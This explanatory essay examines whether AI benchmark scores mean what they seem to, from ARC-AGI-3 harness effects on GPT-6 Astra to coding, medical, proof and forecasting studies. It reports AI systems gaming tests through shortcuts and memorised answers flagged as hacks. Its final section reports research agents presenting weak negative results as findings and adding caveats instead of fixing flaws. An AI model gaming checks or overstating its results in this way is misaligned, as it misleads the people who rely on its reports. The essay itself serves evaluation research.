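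Writing new items for each round avoids the wait. *PotARCin* did this in 2026 with 50 new grid puzzles. Esposito and Zhang recommend a pool of hidden items that testers keep replacing, with public rules for writing and checking them. They expect the cost to rise ever faster as models improve, because few experts can write questions that the best models fail. That seems right for questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam. It fits the ARC tests less well, because their items were hard for models without requiring specialist knowledge. Such items also become harder to find as models catch up, however. Frequent replacement also makes scores hard to compare over time, since a new set may be easier or harder than the last.

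Programs can produce new items with less effort. *Continual-ARC* (2026) uses generators that create and check fresh examples of any ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle. A system meets a long stream of tasks, and its result on each depends on how much of a fixed allowance of feedback it uses, which is close to what Chollet proposed in 2019. Researchers can also use the stream to test whether the system retains a skill until a similar task comes up, and whether experience helps with related tasks it has never met. Fresh examples prevent a model from recalling the answers, but because the original training puzzles are public, it may still recall the rules. A model that already knows the rule needs hardly any feedback, so it looks like an excellent learner.

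Testers can also use several inputs for each rule, as Mondorf and colleagues did in 2026 with ten per puzzle. Suppose a shortcut works on 70% of inputs, while a solver who understands the rule makes a slip on 5%:

| Requirement | Shortcut passes | Solver with the right rule passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| One input, correct | 70% | 95% |
| At least nine of ten correct | 15% | 91% |
| All ten correct | 3% | 60% |

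Requiring solvers to get nine of ten inputs right stops most of the shortcuts and fails few careful solvers. Requiring all ten stops a few more shortcuts but fails 40% of the solvers who understand the rule. Adding inputs makes the test take longer, which matters most when testers are paying people to provide a baseline. It also doesn't stop a shortcut that works on every input the designers generate.

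Grading the derivation as well as the answer is meant to catch lucky guesses and formulas that a model has memorized but can't justify. Ren and colleagues did this in 2026, discounting correct answers that a panel of AI judges had flagged as hacks. This method requires graders who can follow expert work, and the panel disagreed with human experts about a quarter of the time. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can verify every step instead, but someone has to translate the problem into the program's formal language and check that its meaning is unchanged. Graders also have to decide which methods are acceptable, as in the problem about six consecutive primes.

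A test can also discourage guessing by giving more credit for no answer than for a wrong one. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), propose telling the system to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A system with probability *p* of being right can expect

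*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so a system that is 50% sure would lose 1 point on average by guessing.

This does not deter a system that is confident in a shortcut, such as a rule that fits all the demonstrations in a grid puzzle. The score also depends on how well test-takers judge their own confidence. Someone who leaves a question blank despite being 90% sure gives up 0.6 points on average. If people are more cautious than a model, the model could beat them without solving more problems. The human baseline therefore has to come from people who took the test under the same rule and had time to get used to it.

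## One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to resist memorised answers, blind search and general knowledge. Scores still depended heavily on how much of a model's earlier reasoning was available when it chose its next move. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same hidden games. People disagreed about which score measured the model, though nobody disputed either number.

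### What the early harness threw away

The best AI score was 0.26% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. The foundation then reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the foundation found three recurring errors that explained why both models stayed below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

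Even that score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. The company's researchers examined the runs and traced much of the model's confused behavior to the harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model still had a record of its actions, with brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them.

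The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 screens would fit. Games usually take many more actions than that. In two of the shortest games that the AI agents in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finished consistently, successful runs typically took between 157 and 271 actions. By the end of such a game, the official harness would have dropped the opening screens from the model's record.

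OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised the conversation when it grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had measured GPT-5.5 at 0.4%. Fox and colleagues ran it in Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents, and it scored 24.0% on the public games. Those games are easier than the hidden ones, and in Codex the model could also write and run code, so memory doesn't account for the whole difference. Even so, the scores below 1% greatly understated what the models of that spring could do. The reasoning errors in the 160 runs were real, but a model that keeps losing its reasons for earlier moves will make many errors that look like bad reasoning.

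Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had meanwhile scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with OpenAI's 38.3%. The two scores probably come from different sets of games as well as different harnesses. The 38.3% is for public games, while the article describes 30.2% as about four times the previous record, which would fit a record of 7.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hidden games.

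### GPT-6 Astra's scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For GPT-6 Astra, these are the two settings from July. One keeps the model's private reasoning available from one request to the next, and the other, compaction, shortens long conversations.

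ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private games with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. Costs are to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
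| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. The 99.9% is the best of six results that average 98.3%. Each of the 55 semi-private games is worth 1.8 points, and the "high" run beat the "max" run by less than that.

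With the standard harness, reasoning effort greatly affected the score, but more effort didn't always raise it. The model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it might do that thinking privately and then lose it. If so, a score with the standard harness depends partly on where a model writes down its thoughts. Comparing the length and content of the notes at each setting would help to check this.

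### How it compared with people

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Both figures come from the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%. The score doesn't reflect the size of this lead because each level's credit is capped.

GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness is well below 100%, but few if any people would have scored 100% either. From ARC Prize's recordings of human play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The semi-private games are harder for people too, so their average there is probably lower. The model therefore seems to have outscored the average tester even with the standard harness, at least at its three highest effort settings. This comparison is rough because it relies on a developer's own estimate and a different set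 of games. If it is right, the model was ahead of a typical person with either harness, and the choice of harness affected only the size of its lead.

### What the runs cost

Better memory also made the model more efficient, because it didn't have to repeat work it had already done. ARC Prize found that runs with the adapter were about 3.66 times faster. They also used 49% fewer tokens in the 167 cases where the model solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses.

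The best adapter run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize calculates that its human testers cost about $12.78 per attempt, plus the $5 bonus for each game they finished. People completed 42% of their attempts at the public games, so each finished game cost about $35. The model cost roughly ten times as much per game.

ARC Prize also gives a much lower figure for the human cost, based on the electricity a brain would use. At about 20 watts, a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. This is not comparable with the model's cost, because the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings and staff. A fairer comparison would use either the electricity for both or the full price of both.

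### The notes the model wrote for itself

GPT-6 Astra kept its notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, where parts rotate and change length, one note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which gives the level and the direction a central piece is turned. Another gives a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colour codes for the parts to move. A third lists where to click to operate each control. In another game, wa30, the notes record the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player is carrying anything.

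ARC Prize calls these notes a compact symbolic world model. A world model is a representation of how an environment works that lets a system predict what an action will do. The notes are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra identified the objects in the game, worked out what the controls did, and planned several moves ahead. Nobody had told it that s5i5 contains a hub or that parts of it can extend. With the standard harness, the model must also have relied on the notes to some extent, because they were its main way of keeping what it had learned over a long game.

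The example notes are weaker evidence about how the model chooses its moves. A list of positions and plans doesn't include the result of each move, so the model still has to work that out. It may do this by applying the rules in its notes, or in some other way that the notes only partly describe. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in a note and checking whether the model's next moves change to match, or by asking it to predict the results of moves it has never tried. ARC Prize picked the examples to show the model at its best, so we can't tell from them how often its notes were wrong.

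Runs in which the model could execute code provide more direct evidence. In tu93, a maze with guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A program that predicts the next screen and checks the prediction is a world model in the full sense, though part of this one ran outside the language model.

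### Whether the score belongs to the model

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, an article for The Next Web, argues that much of the score is due to the software. The main evidence is the bottom row of the table, where the model scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness.

Constantin also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web's own launch coverage had carried, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize obtained the 99.9% with the adapter and the 7.8% with the standard harness, so the comparison mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better memory. The published results allow a rough separation:

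| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Changing the model added 55 points with the standard harness and about 62 with the harness that keeps reasoning. The second gain is probably larger, since GPT-5.6 Sol would likely score below 38.3% on the harder semi-private games. Constantin is right that the comparison is misleading, but the headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features and scored far below 99.9%.

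The adapter's defenders can also point out that it gives the model memory but no information about the games, including what the keys do, whether there is a goal or how to search for one. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its products. On this view, the standard harness tests the model without the earlier reasoning it normally has.

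Chollet, one of ARC Prize's founders, made a similar distinction in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but Chollet thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

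Comparing the model with people supports using the adapter, because the human players remembered what they had tried and why, even without a scratch pad. To match the standard harness, testers would have to erase a player's train of thought after each move and leave only some jotted notes. Nobody has collected a human baseline under those conditions, but it would probably be much lower.

The standard harness is still worth keeping because it gives all models the same interface and leaves notes that anyone can read. The adapter preserves reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see, so the foundation can't check what a model carries from one move to the next. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That seems reasonable, since a person with a poor memory can learn to take excellent notes. But the test then measures note-taking as well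 as exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels.

### Harnesses that supply more than memory

Some harnesses give a model much more help. A blog post by the technology company Noqta describes one tailored to particular public games. In ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with this harness. A harness like this contains part of the solution, so the high score is weak evidence of the model's own ability.

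Schema, a harness released in July 2026, is a less clear case. It contains no solutions to particular games, but it provides a strategy. As Fox and colleagues describe it, Schema replaces an agent's usual tools with twelve custom ones. The agent writes a function that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen. One tool tests the function against what has happened so far. Another uses it to plan by breadth-first search, checking every single move, then every pair of moves, and so on until a sequence works.

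Schema's reported score on the public games is 99.0%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's with the adapter, but it supports a different claim. The model still has to discover each game's rules, but the harness's designers decided that it should build a simulator, test it and search it for a plan. Those are large parts of the modelling and planning that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure, and Chollet's rule against harnesses made for the benchmark seems to exclude Schema. The 99.0% also takes the better of up to two attempts at each game, while the people in ARC Prize's study had one. If a system has an independent 50% chance of finishing a game on each attempt, a second attempt raises its chance to 75%.

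PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues built, leaves more of the strategy to the model and gives it only about 30 lines of instructions. It writes every screen, action and result to a log file, which can grow past 300,000 lines and which the agent can search with code. Adding the log raised GPT-5.5's score on the public games from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across three models, the gains ranged from 16 to 21 points.

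They then removed tools to find out which ones mattered. All four of these versions had the full log:

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Score |
|---|---:|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search them for text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

A complete record therefore helped little until the model could search and analyse it with code. The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, the player controls two blocks in a maze. With the log, the agent wrote its own simulator of the game and used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 moves, although its instructions hadn't emphasised world models. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In two games where the screen shows nearly everything that matters, the agent did well with or without the log.

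With a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and a limit of 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% on a single attempt and 97.4% on the better of two. Schema's detailed strategy therefore gained very little over a plain log and ordinary programming tools. This suggests that strong models can devise the strategy themselves once they have a full record and can run code. PRO-LONG's best-of-two result cost about $1,750, while Schema cost at least $6,447.

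These results still don't directly show how the models compare with people, who had no computer to search millions of move sequences for them, so ARC Prize treats GPT-6 Astra's results with PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Schema and PRO-LONG results also come from the public games, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of the models they tested may have had an advantage because they came out after ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's 99.9% score avoids the problem of code tools and comes from games that are not public.

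### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Fox and colleagues won first place in the paper track. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

ARC Prize's rules require the programs to run without internet access, so they can't use commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra. Contestants have to get the best performance they can from smaller open models, and they both choose the model and design the harness.

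Frieder's entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To make it small enough for the contest's hardware, Frieder removed some of the model's specialised parts, stored others with three bits per number, and retrained the model to limit the damage. In ARC-AGI-3, each agent makes a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. These files remain available after earlier messages no longer fit in the model's input. The system does not adjust the model's parameters on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game has to be in those files or in the current conversation.

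For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs that turn input grids into output grids. Another agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system had twelve hours on four graphics processors for the grid puzzles, and nine hours on one processor for the games. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, which is not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' 72.56% in the final private evaluation.

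More elaborate software doesn't always help. According to ARC Prize, The Duck, an earlier Tufa Labs entry that won a prize halfway through the contest, let a small open model play by writing and running Python. The team reported that its hand-made tools had made the model perform worse, and that letting the model improvise worked better.

The open systems' scores of 73% to 76% are higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness. It would be wrong to conclude that the open models are more capable, because their developers built the surrounding software for this test. The commercial results that Faisal reports allow a fairer comparison:

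| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained even more from an adapter than OpenAI's models did, so the effect is not limited to one company. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the models, while the standard scores still differ widely. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, so a model can do very well without an adapter. It may take better notes, or it may lose less when the harness discards its private reasoning. There was also a dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. Models tested with nominally the same harness may therefore not have been tested under the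 same conditions.

### What ARC Prize and Gary Marcus made of it

ARC Prize concluded that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed people by the test's measure of action efficiency, and called the model "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading systems can do. ARC Prize is now planning tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Faisal reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require solvers to invent new ideas.

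The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI systems need symbolic world models, and has often criticised claims about language models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model was probably a genuine advance and took its notes as vindication of his view. But he wrote that nobody yet knew the answer to the key question of how robust the ability was. He expected the model to do best where answers can be checked, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also regretted that OpenAI had revealed so little about how the system works. Without those details, the notes are only limited evidence for his view, since a neural network can write symbols without using a symbolic system internally.

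The computer game NetHack provides a small test of robustness. Players explore a dungeon with more than 50 levels, and a single death ends the game. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's best result in five games on a public leaderboard was 20.6%, which means that players went on to win about a fifth of the human games that reached a similar point. This result may not mean that the model's success on ARC-AGI-3 is narrow, because the leaderboard's harness showed the model only the last 16 observations and gave it no tools. With PRO-LONG, the older GPT-5.6 reached 25.7% in its best first game, and 40.8% when it could also search the log of its earlier games.

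## Whether high scores carry over to work outside the test

A software company or health service that hears about a record AI score will want to know how well the system would do the organization's work. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for how well test scores predict a result that matters in itself, called the criterion. In Cronbach and Meehl's factory example, the test used wooden blocks and the criterion was later output.

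Results from real work are scarcer than benchmark scores because the work takes longer and someone has to judge it. Researchers have found that high scores overstated how useful models were in software and medicine, but high-scoring AI systems went on to do real work in mathematics and forecasting.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Even the sound tests in SWE-bench Verified check only part of what a project needs. The maintainers who run an open-source project also care whether new code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact.

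METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measured the difference by having four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 changes written by AI. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

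Such decisions are partly subjective, so METR measured how much they vary by also submitting 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged (added to their official code). The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some had only stylistic faults, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. Objections to style can't explain the whole gap, because even when METR counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable,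 the models' scores were only about half as high as on the tests.

A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that a model could resolve 60% of a project's reported problems to its maintainers' satisfaction. But METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults.

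Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers correctness, style, test quality and whether the change stays within scope. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

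Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder version of the benchmark, with tasks from 55% more projects. Its instructions deliberately leave some requirements unstated. For example, a prompt may mention a bug in one part of the code when a parallel part has the same bug, which a thorough programmer would also fix. By contrast, a task in the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark lists which features to build, which to leave out and how much faster the new code must run.

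When FrontierCode 2.0 launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because a solution that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others. If all tasks count equally, Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared the blocking criteria at least 45.5% of the time.

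Cognition lists no human score for comparison. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because its audits found mistakes in the merged code. Code that maintainers accepted might therefore also lose points. The scores show that models often fall short of a high standard, but not that they do worse than ordinary professional programmers.

### What a correlation can and can't predict

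Researchers often measure criterion validity as the correlation, across models, between test scores and performance on work outside the test. A strong correlation helps to rank a varied group of models, but it is less useful for predicting how well one particular model will do that work.

Cognition's results for eight models on the old and new versions of its benchmark illustrate the difference. Both versions are tests, but the new one can serve as a proxy for a harder job. The last column shows the scores predicted by a straight line fitted to all eight pairs of scores.

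| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Predicted from version 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 26.0% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 17.1% |

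The correlation is very high (*r* is about 0.94), but every model scored 9 to 27 points lower on the new version. A correlation does not reflect such drops, so it can be nearly perfect even when the test greatly overstates how well every model will do.

SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth and scored 8 points below the score predicted for it. The typical error of such predictions is about *s*√(1 − *r*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the results being predicted. Here it is nearly 4 points, after correcting for the small number of models. For a new model with an average score on version 1.1, the 95% range for its version 2.0 score would be about 19% to 39%, which includes the scores of five of the eight models in the table.

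The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Here it comes mostly from two strong models and two weak ones. Among the four in the middle, the correlation is −0.42, so the higher scorers on version 1.1 tended to do slightly worse on version 2.0. Four models are too few to show a real reversal, but a buyer choosing between models of similar strength would learn little from their old scores. A correlation calculated from earlier models also would not show whether a developer had trained a new model specifically for the test.

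### Medical exams and people with symptoms

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether these models could help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

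The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. One group consulted GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+. People in the fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants then named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better than the people who used the models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people with or without a model.

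The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from people leaving out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. The models also made errors. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. More of the loss came when people used the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about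 a third of them correct, and people were little better than chance at picking out the right ones.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions on a scenario's conditions right, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario answered correctly. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. But this comparison mostly reflects differences between scenarios, and three models are too few to show whether a model that does better on exams also tends to help people more.

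Altering the exam questions would have helped detect memorised answers, but it would not have revealed how poorly people did when using the models. Doctors wrote the scenarios for the study, and the models were good at naming conditions when given the full scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and their results for each scenario did not predict those of real participants.

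A model's better knowledge does not always help trained users either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, while the model alone did better than both groups. In another study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them.

The models in the main study date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well today's models would do with patients, but much stronger evidence that an exam score isn't enough to predict this.

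### Proofs of open problems

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These problems have known solutions and can be solved in a few hours, so it was unclear whether success on them would carry over to research.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems that someone has solved without yet publishing the solution. In June 2026, Howlett reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second set right. A score of 60% on ten problems has a standard error of about 15 points, but the result already made it hard to argue that models could solve only contest problems.

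Taylor notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results that summer, with proofs that others could check. By August, the forecaster Robert de Neufville treated it as settled in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models could solve important open problems. High contest scores came before these results, but no one could have predicted from the scores alone how long the next step would take.

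A new proof avoids most of the problems that make other scores hard to interpret. If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data. The model may have been trained on papers containing useful ideas, but the mathematicians who failed to solve the problem have read such papers too. A shortcut doesn't help either, because the proof has to justify every step. The answer could still be in an old, obscure publication that everyone overlooked, so a literature search is a sensible check.

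A published proof shows that an AI system can solve at least one such problem, but unlike a test score, it doesn't show how often the system succeeds, because most failed attempts go unreported. First Proof is designed to measure this success rate. For its third set, described in *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the organisers chose ten problems in advance and gave each of five AI systems one attempt at each problem. About 30 experts then reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. They scored correctness separately from clarity and from whether a solution credited earlier work, so a correct but unreadable proof did not earn full marks.

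### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting contests also use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to both people and AI systems. On 20 August 2026, an AI system was in first place and a person in second, according to de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won before. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

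A more controlled comparison by Metaculus, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

The lead of 0.26 points had a *p*-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time. The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to a lead of about 6.5 for the professionals. That rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but either side could still have a modest advantage.

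The best people may still be ahead, judging by the individual rankings. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. These results don't contradict the Metaculus Cup result, which involved different entrants. First place in an open contest also depends partly on luck, because it goes to the best single result among many.

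As with ForecastBench, a system can't have memorised outcomes that haven't happened yet. One that copied its odds from a prediction market would show less forecasting skill but might still be useful to a client. The contest also resembles the work outside it, because a government or company that wants the probability of an election result needs much the same thing as Metaculus does. But someone still has to choose the right question and decide what to do with the answer.

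### What the fields have in common

The cases differ in how people judge success, in how much the task leaves unsaid, and in whether the result depends on someone else:

| Work | What decides success | Does the task include what the system needs? | Who has to act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving an open problem | Each step is valid | Largely | Nobody, for the proof to be correct |
| Forecasting an event | What happens | No, but the system can look for it | Nobody, for the forecast to be accurate |
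| Changing a project's code | Maintainers' judgement | No, many conventions are unstated | Maintainers have to accept it and look after it |
| Advising someone who is ill | The person's decision | No, the person has to supply it | The person has to follow good advice |

Checkable answers can't fully explain whether high scores carry over to work outside the test. The medical scenarios had agreed answers, and the models usually found the conditions when given all the information. The models were of little help because ordinary people had to describe the symptoms and choose among the suggestions. A forecaster also starts with incomplete information, but a bot can search the news without relying on a person to know which details matter.

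Much of the difficulty in programming comes from unwritten requirements. A benchmark that spells them out tests whether a model can follow instructions, and a model may be excellent at that but often fail to infer what a maintainer would want. Letting the model ask questions or revise its work after a review might close much of the gap, but METR's study did not test this.

The studies also tested models of different ages. The medical study used models from 2024 and METR's used none newer than 2025, while the proofs and the forecasting results come from 2026. Some of the apparent difference between fields may therefore exist only because newer models are better. FrontierCode 2.0 is the best evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since it tested current or nearly current models and still found them well below its standard.

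### The argument about verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a program or a known answer can show whether it succeeded, and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI. Most tests of progress towards it use verifiable tasks, such as making a program train faster. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has improved rapidly at these tasks, but research also involves choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and noticing when an approach has failed.

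Their evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team that also includes Bommasani and Narayanan. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent was based on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power and internet access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

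The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

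Poor feedback doesn't fully explain these failures. The agents repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

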